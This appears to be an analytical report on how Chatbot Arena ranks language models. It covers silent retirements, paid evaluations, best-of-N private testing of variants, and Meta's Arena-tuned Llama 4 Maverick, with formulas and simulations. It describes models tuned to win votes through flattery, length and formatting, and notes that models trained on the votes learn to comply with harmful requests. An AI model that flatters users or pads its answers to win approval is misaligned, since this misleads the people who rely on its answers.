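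Arena's stated policy on how often to show each model has changed several times. In December 2024, according to Singh and colleagues, it committed to a consistent sampling rate across models. By September 2025, public models with higher or more uncertain scores were more likely to be selected. Since April 2026, the chance of selection has been "typically uniform, with adjustments", for example to show new or leading models more often.

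A uniform default is fairer to small developers than a rule that explicitly rewards high scores. However, the exception for leading models could bring back much of the old inequality, depending on the size of the adjustments, which Arena's policy does not specify. The policy also sets probabilities only for public models, so Arena decides how often a private variant appears.

When Arena retires a model, the developer stops receiving prompts and votes for it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in battles, including 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of models in the two open groups. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. They call the other retirements "silent" because Arena didn't notify the developers. They also state that 64% of the silently retired models were open, but the rates for each group imply that open models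 made up just over half of the 205. The two figures may differ because they treat the 47 listed models differently.

About 20% of proprietary models were still active, compared with about 12% of open ones, a large relative difference even though retirement rates differed by only eight or nine points. When a large company's old model is retired, the company usually has a newer one on the site and keeps receiving prompts, but a small lab may lose its only source of them.

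Under the policy at the time, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three developers offered strictly better models at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues complain that nobody could check this rule, partly because "and/or" leaves unclear whether one condition is enough, and partly because many models are free on Arena and have no obvious price. Some retirements are unavoidable, such as when a developer switches a model off.

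Since September 2025, Arena's policies have committed it to publicly listing all models retired from battles, as it promised in its reply, which should end the undisclosed retirements. But the newer policies also give Arena more freedom over which models to retire, because they list possible reasons only as examples.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the leaderboard

In 2024 LMSYS wrote that Arena was paid for only by gifts of money, cloud credits or credits for using models, all given without conditions. In September 2025 LMArena began selling AI Evaluations, a service for laboratories and other businesses. According to LMArena's announcement, customers get detailed evaluations based on the volunteers' feedback, "representative samples of feedback data" and deadlines for delivery of the results.

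LMArena presented these samples as a way to audit the results. A laboratory whose model scored badly on legal questions will want to read some of the battles it lost to find out why. It could also train on those battles, unless the contract forbids it. So the paid service is another way for developers to obtain votes, as well as a source of advice.

The service's annualised revenue was more than $30 million by December 2025, and Angelopoulos announced in June 2026 that it had passed $100 million within eight months of the launch. Annualised revenue scales up a shorter period's revenue to a full year, so Arena hadn't necessarily earned $100 million. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue isn't recurring like a subscription's. A few very large evaluations could therefore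 raise the figure a lot.

He also said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, companies that supply human feedback for post-training. If Arena sold only a ranking and publicity, it would probably compete for marketing budgets instead. So laboratories seem to value its service partly as a way to improve their models, even if some never train on the conversations themselves.

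Arena ranks the models of companies that pay it, which is a conflict of interest. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, infers from Arena's rapid growth that most of its early revenue came from a few leading laboratories and large businesses. If so, losing one of them could cost Arena a large part of its income. Sacra also says that Arena charges customers more as they use more battles, votes and prompts. Arena would then earn more when a laboratory tests more variants, and the laboratory would receive more prompts with each test.

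When it launched the service, LMArena said that it evaluates all models by the same method and gives nobody preferential treatment. It promised to keep the public ranking free, to reserve a "sizable portion" of appearances for public and open-source models, and to offer flexible pricing to non-profits and developers of open-weight models. Under its current policy, Arena can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and it publishes the score at the end, so a paying customer can't suppress a bad result for a released model but can still withdraw an unreleased model. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes Arena as saying in October 2026 that the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe AI is in real people's hands and that it was taking on that role.

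These commitments do more to protect the scores than to equalise access to data. Arena could calculate every score honestly and still give its customers more votes to learn from than anyone else gets. Arena also decides how many private variants it has room for, how often each one appears and how much conversation data to return, and all of these decisions affect companies that pay it.

I have seen no evidence in Arena's records or in the work of Singh and colleagues that a customer has bought a better score.

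Outsiders can rerun Arena's published code on the votes it releases, which would help expose errors in the calculation. They can't use those votes to check whether a customer's private variants received extra battles, because Arena had removed those battles from the datasets that Singh and colleagues examined.

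## Private testing of many variants

A company about to release a language model usually has several candidates that share a base model but have had slightly different post-training. One may be better at code and another at writing letters. Singh and colleagues describe the final choice as a compromise across many tests. On Chatbot Arena, developers can instead enter all the candidates under code names, wait for volunteers to vote and release the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants tested.

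### How a private test works

The rules date from March 2024, when LMSYS invited developers to test models that the public could not yet download or use. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena gives each variant its own code name and pairs it only with public models in battles. The variant stays on the site until its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then privately sends the developer the results and removes the variant.

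The developer doesn't have to release anything it has tested. Arena's ranking includes only publicly available models, so a variant that does badly and isn't released never appears there. Someone who sees a new model in third place can't tell whether it was the developer's only candidate or the best of thirty.

### Counting the code names

Developers don't usually announce these tests, so Singh and colleagues counted them by asking anonymous models who had trained them, in battles collected between January and March 2025. On the main ranking, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and 4 to Cohere, which was running its own experiment. They attributed no more than two to any other company and found none from academic laboratories. In a smaller sample of about 500 battles between models that can read images, they found 16 more from Meta.

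A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Fourteen of Meta's 27 variants named Meta or its Llama models more than 20 times each, but two did so only once. Several experimental models from Arena's own team answered that they were ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them. A model that another company built on Llama could likewise have been attributed to Meta by mistake. But the sample probably also missed some variants. Singh and colleagues couldn't identify the owners of 14 anonymous models. They also found only six variants from Cohere, while Arena counted nine over a slightly longer period.

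Even if the count is right, Meta didn't necessarily choose one model out of 27. The variants appeared in the weeks before it released Llama 4, a family of models, so some may have been candidates for different places in that family. Others may have been successive attempts. Singh and colleagues write in one place that Meta tested all 27 in March, but they recorded at least two of them in battles in February. They never saw the variants' scores, so they couldn't tell which ones Meta compared with each other.

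The researchers suspect the practice began before the period they sampled. A Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI overtook it on 20 November, and a different Gemini model took the lead a day later. That is hard to explain unless Google had more than one version ready, though it doesn't show how many Google had tested. The practice continued after the study. In December 2025, TestingCatalog's *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena* described unreleased Google models on the site.

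### Why the highest score is too high

Picking the highest of several Arena scores raises the expected score even if the models are no better. In the same way, a roll of one die averages 3.5, while the higher of two rolls averages about 4.5.

Singh and colleagues prove this for N variants whose scores are independent draws from the same distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that one variant scores *x* or less. The highest score is *x* or less only if all N scores are, which has probability $F(x)^N$. The expected gain from taking the highest score is then

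$$E[\text{highest}] - E[\text{one}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(x) - F(x)^N \right) dx$$

A number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when raised to a power of two or more, so the integrand is positive wherever the result is uncertain. The gain is therefore positive whenever N is at least two and the scores vary.

The proof applies whatever makes the scores vary, and there are two quite different reasons why they might. One variant may have met kinder voters or easier opponents by chance, or it may really suit Arena's volunteers better than the others do. Write the measured score of variant *k* as

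$$S_k = \mu + t_k + e_k$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the developer's variants, $t_k$ is the true difference between this variant and that average, and $e_k$ is the luck of the votes. Suppose both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $\tau$ for the true differences and $\sigma$ for the luck. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread. About two thirds of values fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The winner's expected lead over the average variant is

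$$c_N \sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. It is about 0.56 for two variants and 1.54 for ten. A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$ of the lead is real, and the rest is luck.

Take ten variants with a true spread of 15 points and vote noise of 10. The combined spread is about 18 points, so the winner should lead the average variant by about 28. Of these, about 19 points will persist when new volunteers vote, and about 8.5 will vanish. The same spreads give these results for other numbers of variants:

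| Variants tested | Winner's expected lead | Part that persists | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 27.7 | 19.2 | 8.5 |
| 27 | 36.0 | 24.9 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 40.5 | 28.1 | 12.5 |

Both spreads are illustrative. Noise of 10 points is realistic, since a score based on 1,200 votes against equal opponents would have roughly that much. The true spread of 15 points is a guess, because developers don't publish the scores of the variants they reject.

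The first few variants bring most of the gain. Testing 50 variants instead of 10 adds only about 13 points. A developer could gain more by testing in rounds, building a second batch of variants from the winner of the first. If the new batch were equally varied, the part of the gain that persists would grow by a similar amount again.

### What fresh votes can't remove

The 19 points that persist reflect a lasting preference among Arena's volunteers, but not necessarily better answers for everyone else. A variant might earn those points by reasoning more accurately, which would help nearly all users, or by being more cheerful and better at riddles, which might help only on Arena.

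Suppose the 15-point spread in the example comes from independent differences in the variants' general quality, with a standard deviation of 9 points, and in their fit with Arena's particular prompts and voters, with a standard deviation of 12. (Independent spreads combine as squares, and 9² + 12² = 15².) The winner's lead of about 28 points then consists of about 7 from general quality, 12 from fit with Arena and 8.5 from luck. Fresh votes would remove the 8.5 points from luck but not the 12 from fit, however many people voted, because the new votes would come from the same kind of volunteers sending the same kinds of prompts.

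These figures are invented too, and if Arena's crowd resembled a developer's customers, nearly all the persistent gain would be useful to those customers. Some experienced users doubt the resemblance. Andrej Karpathy, a former engineer at OpenAI and Tesla, became suspicious after a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the rest on Arena but did worse in his own use, according to The Decoder. Claude 3.5, which he found among the best for everyday work, ranked much lower. One person's experience can't settle which model was better, but his is what one would expect if a model suited Arena more than it suited him.

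### The argument over 100 points and 11 points

Singh et al. and Arena each simulated the gain from private testing. Their estimates differ by about a factor of ten, mostly because they allowed different things to vary.

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as they added more. Their paper gives two incompatible results. According to the chapter's opening summary, ten variants raise the maximum by about 100 points, but according to the main text, 20 variants raise it by about 50. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Their NeurIPS slides give no figure for the gain, so neither result is safe to quote as the paper's finding.

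In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had drawn scores directly from a bell curve without simulating any votes, and that the result depended entirely on the curve's width, which they had chosen arbitrarily. The criticism was fair. The revised paper describes a simulation with sample battles and Bradley-Terry scores, which partly addresses it, but Singh and colleagues still had to choose how much the variants differ. The 100-point figure may be left over from the earlier simulation.

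Arena then ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data. It entered identical copies of a model, so only luck could separate their scores. With 50 copies and 3,000 votes, the best score was about 11 points too high. The rough method behind the figures above gives about 14, but it ignores ties, and accounting for them would lower that estimate. Arena's estimate of the effect of luck is therefore believable, but Singh and colleagues' figures also include real differences between variants.

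The 11 points also depend on the number of votes. Arena assumed in its note that a variant has at least 3,000, but wrote in its reply that it used to list privately tested models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so 11 points at 3,000 votes would be about 13 at 2,000 and 19 at 1,000, the current minimum.

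A few points can change a model's place near the top of the ranking. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model was winning only 58% of battles against the model in 20th place. That is a gap of about 56 points, or an average of about three per place, so an 11-point error could lift a model by three or four places.

Hays and colleagues also tested how extra copies of a model affect a ranking. They treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores, added between one and five copies of a model and generated new votes. Adding a single copy moved some models' best copy up seven or more places. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair of models, such as coding, and for models whose scores were close to many others. They call this a "lottery ticket" effect, because each copy is another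 chance to be lucky. If ten developers each entered one equally good model, each would have a 10% chance of first place, but if one of them entered five copies, its chance would be about 36%. The study doesn't match private testing exactly, because all its copies stay on the public ranking, but it shows that the noise Arena calls negligible in points can move a model several places.

### How quickly the luck disappears

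Arena's strongest point against the large estimates is that voting continues after release, and a variant that scored well by luck in its private test is no more likely than any other to be lucky in later votes. Hays and colleagues agree that private testing gives no advantage from noise if the public ranking uses only votes collected after release.

If Arena keeps the earlier votes in the calculation, the error from luck shrinks more slowly. Suppose a variant's score is 8.5 points too high after 1,200 votes. After another 1,200 votes, it would still be about four points too high, and reducing the error to one point would take about 9,000 new votes. A popular model eventually collects that many, but its developer quotes the score on launch day, when the error is largest.

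Arena doesn't accept that the persistent part is an error. It writes in its note that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job", and argues in its reply that any sizeable gain must come from a real improvement in the model. The Decoder also quotes Arena's team as saying that optimising for millions of people's preferences is positive. This argument is good but incomplete. A developer has to choose one candidate, and thousands of votes from strangers are probably a better guide than the tastes of its own staff. Users benefit if the developer releases the variant that people like more.

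Private testing is less beneficial when volunteers prefer a variant that is worse at something Arena rarely tests. For example, a company might have one candidate that handles long contracts well and another that is more fun to chat with. Arena's volunteers would prefer the second, and the ranking would reflect that accurately, but the first could still be the better choice if the company's customers mostly work with long contracts.

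Selection also affects comparisons between companies. Singh and colleagues simulated a weaker family of models whose developer tested several variants and a stronger family whose developer submitted one, and found that the weaker family could end up ahead. With the spreads used above, a developer whose variants average 10 points less than a rival's could test ten and release one that is truly about 9 points better on Arena than the rival's typical variant. The ranking of the two released models would be right, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of which company builds better models, because the rival might well have had an equally good variant that it never tested.

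According to The Decoder, Arena's team objected that the simulations treat all variants as equally strong, when real versions often differ. But differences in strength make private testing more useful to a developer, who gains more by finding the best variant.

### Two tests on the live site

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves with Cohere's Aya Vision models, which can read images. They first entered two identical copies of the smaller model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

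Arena complained that Singh and colleagues had left out the margins of error, which the revised paper includes. The margins are about 21 points either way for each copy, so the two intervals overlap heavily. Two identical models with such margins would score 17 or more points apart about a quarter of the time, so the 17-point gap is not unusual. It confirms that luck alone can separate identical models by several places, which Arena doesn't dispute. A developer who keeps the higher score gains only 8.5 points over the average of the two copies, half the gap between them.

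The second test compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been finalists by Cohere's internal measures, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The intervals overlap slightly, but equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so the versions probably differed in how well they suited Arena. The true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points.

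The dispute depends on how much a developer's variants usually differ, which one pair of versions can't show. By the bell-curve method, a gap of 38 points is compatible with a combined spread of anywhere from 12 points, most or all of which could be noise, to several hundred. The researchers chose these two versions for their different strengths, so the gap may be larger than usual. A second round of votes on both would have helped to separate luck from lasting differences, but the experiment had only one. A much better test would collect a few thousand votes for each of ten or more candidates from several companies, then repeat the voting with new volunteers. Arena already has most of the data, since it has run the private tests.

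### Who knew about it, and who could do it

Singh and colleagues describe the testing of many variants as an undisclosed policy for a few preferred companies. Arena replies that its policy on unreleased models has been public since 1 March 2024 and is open to any developer.

Each side is partly right about disclosure. Readers of Arena's 2024 policy could learn that developers tested unreleased models anonymously. But in its response to the paper, Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not make this clear. A reader could reasonably have assumed that each model got one preview. Cohere had been submitting models since March 2024 but learned of the parallel tests only that November, when it asked about something else.

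It is harder to judge whether access was equal. Arena argues that larger companies simply build more models, and points out that it helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This shows that a smaller company could get private tests once it knew to ask, but not that others knew. Cohere's total also includes the variants it entered to study the practice.

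Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic groups and infer that Arena told only certain developers about private testing. Academic variants could also be absent because a university group may have only one version worth testing, or may publish its weights as soon as a model is ready, after which the model no longer counts as unreleased. Singh and colleagues name no developer that asked for private tests and was refused. Still, LMArena said in 2025 only that it did its best to honour requests within its capacity, and it has published no rule for allocating that capacity when requests exceed it, so some developers may get more private tests than others even if all are allowed to request them.

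### Preliminary scores and later rules

Arena changed its rules after the dispute. In its reply, it said it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Most of the gain from testing variants comes from the first ten, so this rule would have missed much of that gain.

The rule that LMArena adopted by September 2025 is broader and vaguer. It marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary after release until "enough fresh votes" have come in, without giving a number. It also explicitly allows all developers to test multiple variants, subject to the system's constraints. Arena kept both provisions in April 2026. The policy doesn't specify whether votes from the private test stay in the final score.

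The April 2026 policy also covers models that appear on Arena shortly before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it to the public within two weeks of the score's publication. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the public version. This protects readers against a score that belongs to another model, a problem that arose with Llama 4.

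A preliminary label means that luck may have affected a new model's score, and fresh votes gradually reduce that effect. But Arena's rules don't require anyone to publish how many variants the developer tried or how the rejected ones scored, so outsiders still can't estimate how much of the score came from selection.

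## What the Llama 4 case shows

In April 2025, two versions of the same Llama 4 model ranked 30 places apart on Chatbot Arena. Meta had tuned the higher-ranked version for conversation and released the other to the public. Outsiders rarely get to compare two such versions, so this is unusually good evidence of how much tuning for Arena can raise a model's rank.

### From second place to 32nd

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as a general-purpose model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) listed an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick among the model's selling points. Two items later, Meta invited readers to download Maverick.

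The wording was accurate but easy to misread. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first wrote that Maverick was in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He added a correction after realising that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many people commented that Llama 4 behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message).

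On 8 April Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena called the model "customized" to "optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

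Such a low ranking doesn't make the public Maverick a bad model. The Decoder pointed out that score differences were often marginal and older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above the widely used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On a combination of seven standard tests, the public Maverick came out ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and slightly behind DeepSeek's V3. *Llama 4 Maverick*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release.

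### What Meta's people said

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed early complaints about Llama 4's quality on the services running it, which he said would need several days to get their set-ups right. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Set-up problems could explain part of the public version's low rank, since Arena had tested it within a week of its release.

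They can't explain the whole gap, because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later confirmed the tuning. In a podcast interview quoted by Willison on 1 May 2025, he said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He also complained that rankings like Arena's often reflect uses that differ from what normal people do in Meta's products. Zuckerberg had an interest in making the public version's rank look unimportant, but no obvious reason to invent the tuning.

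Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter in a Financial Times interview in early 2026. He said Llama 4's published results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He added that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved, though Zuckerberg had sounded relaxed on the podcast. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and, by his own account, had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his remarks are probably second-hand. They are still consistent with what Meta did on Arena.

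### How the answers differed

The Decoder reported that in the published battles, the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The public version lacked this expressive style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In an extreme example from Surge AI, which competes with Arena in selling human evaluation, someone asked the tuned Maverick for the time and got several bulleted options with bold text and emojis. A language model without a clock can't know the time, and one sentence explaining this would have been enough.

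Flattery is harder to count than emojis. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from the same month, tried to measure tone by having a Gemini model sort answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. One "very positive" example answers a question about which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. It calls the question delightful, names James Dean, and adds several paragraphs about Dean's love for the dog. LMArena doesn't identify the model that wrote it, but the example shows the sort of answer the class contains.

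Very positive answers beat neutral ones about 64% of the time. Cheerfulness alone may not account for the 14 percentage points above an even split, because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models.

Voters' preference for long and tidy answers is wider than this one case. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI model decide which answer in each Arena battle showed more of a given trait, then compared its choices with the votes. Their measure is

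$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the agreement between the trait and the votes beyond chance, and relevance is the share of battles in which one answer shows more of the trait. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity had 0.16, and factual correctness had 0.11. If one answer were better structured in every battle, a strength of 0.17 would mean that voters chose the better-structured answer 58.5% of the time.

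The measure gives extra weight to differences that come up often, and two answers can differ in layout far more often than in accuracy, so the result doesn't show that voters care more about headings than truth. Still, a developer looking for easy points could reasonably start with layout and length. Findeis and colleagues also found that voters tended not to choose answers that expressed more uncertainty.

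### Taking style out of the score

Arena had been trying to correct for this since August 2024, when LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control. Style control adds length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation, almost as if they were extra competitors with strengths of their own.

The first step is to measure four things in each answer: its length in tokens, and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The calculation then compares the two answers on each feature. If answer A has an amount $f_A$ of it and answer B has $f_B$, the comparison starts from a fraction:

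$$d = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the comparison proportional. A difference of 20 tokens gives a fraction of about 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but about 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. The calculation then rescales $d$ to a number $z$ so that the four features share a common scale.

The last step is to fit the strengths of the models and the values of the style features to the votes together:

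$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Each $\beta$ is a model's strength, and each $\gamma$ is the weight of one style feature. A model's usual length is the same in every battle, so the calculation estimates the weight of length mainly from battles in which a model writes more or less than usual for that pairing. Arena then ranks the models by $\beta$ alone.

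LMSYS estimated $\gamma$ at 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer has an advantage of about 43 rating points, and an answer one standard deviation higher in all three kinds of formatting has an advantage of about 13.

Style control could move a model many places in the rankings. In the first results, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

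The experimental Maverick, however, fell only from second to fifth. Its score was 1417 without style control and 1307 with it, but the two scores come from separate calculations, and only differences between models within the same calculation are meaningful. The 110-point difference therefore doesn't measure the effect of style. The drop of three places is only slightly more informative, because places near the top can be further apart than places lower down.

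To find how much of the gap came from measured style, one would need both versions' scores before and after the adjustment:

$$\text{style's share} = 1 - \frac{\beta_{\text{experimental}} - \beta_{\text{public}}}{S_{\text{experimental}} - S_{\text{public}}}$$

Here the $\beta$ values are the scores under style control, on the usual rating scale, and the $S$ values are the ordinary scores. The public version's adjusted score matters as much as the experimental version's, since removing the effect of style may raise the score of a model that writes plainly. But the experimental version's fifth place suggests that length, headings, lists and bold text were only part of its advantage.

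Some of the rest probably came from style that the adjustment missed. A trait that appears in all of a model's answers, such as praise for the user, counts towards the model's strength if the calculation has no feature for it. When LMArena added tone and emojis to the calculation in April 2025, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 placed lower than in the ordinary ranking, and Claude 3.7 placed higher.

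Emojis made almost no difference. Their coefficient was −0.004, compared with 0.238 for length and 0.029 for a very positive tone. Surge is therefore probably wrong to list emojis among the easiest ways to gain rank, at least for the average model.

Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS warned that length may correlate with quality, for example when a model works through a maths problem step by step and is more likely to get it right. The adjustment would then attribute part of a real improvement to style. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting, which would be a better test than any adjustment made after people have voted.

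### Voters or prompts?

The differences in style suggest that Meta gained mainly by suiting Arena's voters. It may also have gained by training on the kinds of request that Arena's visitors send, or the experimental version may simply have been a better chatbot. These explanations predict different results if somebody changes the judges or the prompts:

| Source of the experimental version's lead | Other judges, Arena's prompts | Arena's voters, everyday prompts |
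|---|---|---|
| Suiting the voters | Lead shrinks | Lead persists |
| Suiting the prompts | Lead persists | Lead shrinks |
| General improvement | Lead persists | Lead persists |

Outsiders can run the first test. They have the experimental version's answers to more than 2,000 prompts, and they can download the public version and run it on the same prompts. Other judges could then compare the two sets of answers without knowing which version wrote them, and perhaps be given time to check facts.

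People outside Meta can't run the second test, because the company didn't release the experimental version. They can't ask it to explain a visa rule or summarise a contract, or check whether tuning it harder for conversation made it worse at other tasks. It may well have, since Meta wrote that the biggest challenge in Maverick's post-training was balancing image understanding, reasoning and conversation.

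Sorting the published battles by topic would help a little. If the experimental version beat its rivals by unusual margins on riddles but not on code, that would suggest prompts mattered more. But a topic with 10% of the battles would have only about 200, so the margin of error on its win rate would be about seven percentage points. The battles also pair the experimental version with other companies' models, so the comparison would need similar figures for the public version.

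Luck probably explains little of the 30-place gap. Meta had tested 27 private variants before the launch and may have picked one that scored well by chance, but the 11 points that Arena attributes to luck would account for only a few of those places.

The public Maverick also handled long texts badly, which Arena's prompts didn't test. Meta had advertised a capacity of a million tokens, but in a test of understanding long stories, run by the fiction site Fiction.live, the model scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Arena capped prompts at 12,000 characters, so its volunteers couldn't have exposed this weakness in either version.

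Surge's wider complaint is about the voters. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about as often as they would have disagreed with random votes if they had only two options. In one battle, the winning answer claimed that a nine-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge has a commercial reason to find the votes poor, and its figure is hard to reconcile with the 73% to 83% agreement that Arena's founders found among graduate students. The cake pan example shows that a wrong answer can win, but not how often the tuned Maverick won that way.

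### Contractors and the web-development ranking

A case involving xAI seems to have concerned prompts more than voters. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Business Insider reported in July 2025 on contractor projects meant to raise the coding rank of xAI's Grok. Contractors on Scale AI's Outlier platform allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the tasks on WebDev Arena, a separate ranking for models that build web pages.

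LMArena's chief executive replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. That is a fair defence, since practice at building web pages should help anyone who wants one, but it is weaker if the contractors copied the habits of Arena's visitors so closely that other customers gained little. This account is second-hand, and without scores from before and after the projects, we can't tell whether they worked.

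### The rule that the models must match

Singh and colleagues complained in 2025 that a model on Arena's ranking was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. Arena's April 2026 rule addresses this for scores listed before a model's general release by requiring the developer to confirm in writing that the two are identical. The developer must also announce the early access publicly, let visitors choose the model by name and talk to it, and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days.

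Meta could not have given that confirmation for the experimental Maverick. But developers could still tailor answers to Arena's voters under this rule. Arena lets developers choose the system prompt for a public model, and the policy doesn't specify whether that prompt must match the one customers get. A developer could keep the model identical and use the system prompt to ask for longer, warmer answers on Arena. It could also tune a model for Arena's voters as heavily as Meta did, as long as it then released that model to everyone.

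## What training on Arena data gains and costs

Training on Arena's conversations changes a developer's models, whereas private testing only helps it choose among models it has already built. Nvidia has described such training in its published recipes, and an experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests it can greatly improve a small model's answers to Arena-like prompts. Models trained on the votes also learn habits few developers would want, such as complying with harmful requests.

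### Five ways to use the data

What a developer can do with Arena's data depends on which parts of it the developer has.

| Method | What it needs from Arena | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on conversations | Prompts and answers | How other models answer Arena's prompts |
| Training a reward model | Prompts, both answers and votes | What Arena's voters like |
| Practice in reinforcement learning | Prompts | To do well on Arena's requests, by a standard the developer picks |
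| Generating similar prompts | A sample of prompts | Much the same, without the original prompts |
| Reweighting other data | The mix of topics and languages | Strength in the requests that are common on Arena |

In fine-tuning, the developer shows the model a prompt and an example answer, then adjusts the model so that this answer becomes more likely. If the prompt is $x$ and the answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training reduces

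$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. The model learns to imitate its examples, so a lot depends on who wrote them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns to produce ones that a reward model or another checker scores highly. The prompts determine what the model practises, and the scorer determines what counts as a good answer. A developer can therefore use Arena's prompts without adopting its voters' tastes. For example, housing lawyers could score the letters to landlords, and the model would get better at a common Arena request without learning to add emojis.

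### Nvidia's recipes

Most leading companies publish little about their training data. The chipmaker Nvidia, however, releases its Nemotron models for anyone to download and describes their training in long reports, several of which mention Arena.

According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia took fine-tuning prompts from the LMSYS conversations Zheng and colleagues released in 2023 and from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a free chatbot. Nvidia had newer models from OpenAI and Alibaba write new answers, then play the user and continue the conversations. This taught the Nano model to handle the kinds of requests Arena's visitors send, but not to copy the answers they had voted for.

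Nvidia used Arena votes to train its reward model, a large Qwen3 model from Alibaba that learned to read two answers, write out their strengths and weaknesses, and then score them. The training data combined HelpSteer3 (a collection of human judgments), synthetic safety examples and the commercially usable part of a public release of 140,000 Arena battles. That release includes both answers as well as the votes, so it is more useful for training than Arena's *FAQ* suggests.

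Nvidia's reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking from 1, if the first answer is far better, to 6, if the second is. During training it earned

$$R = -10F - |h_1 - h_1^*| - |h_2 - h_2^*| - |q - q^*|$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are its helpfulness scores, $q$ is its ranking, the starred values are the correct ones from the data, and $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct values are 4, 2 and 2. A prediction of 3, 2 and 3 earns −2, because two of its numbers are off by one.

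Nvidia then used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. The Nano model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model compared each answer with the next one, and the last with the first. This took 16 comparisons per prompt instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. An answer's basic reward was its average score from its two comparisons.

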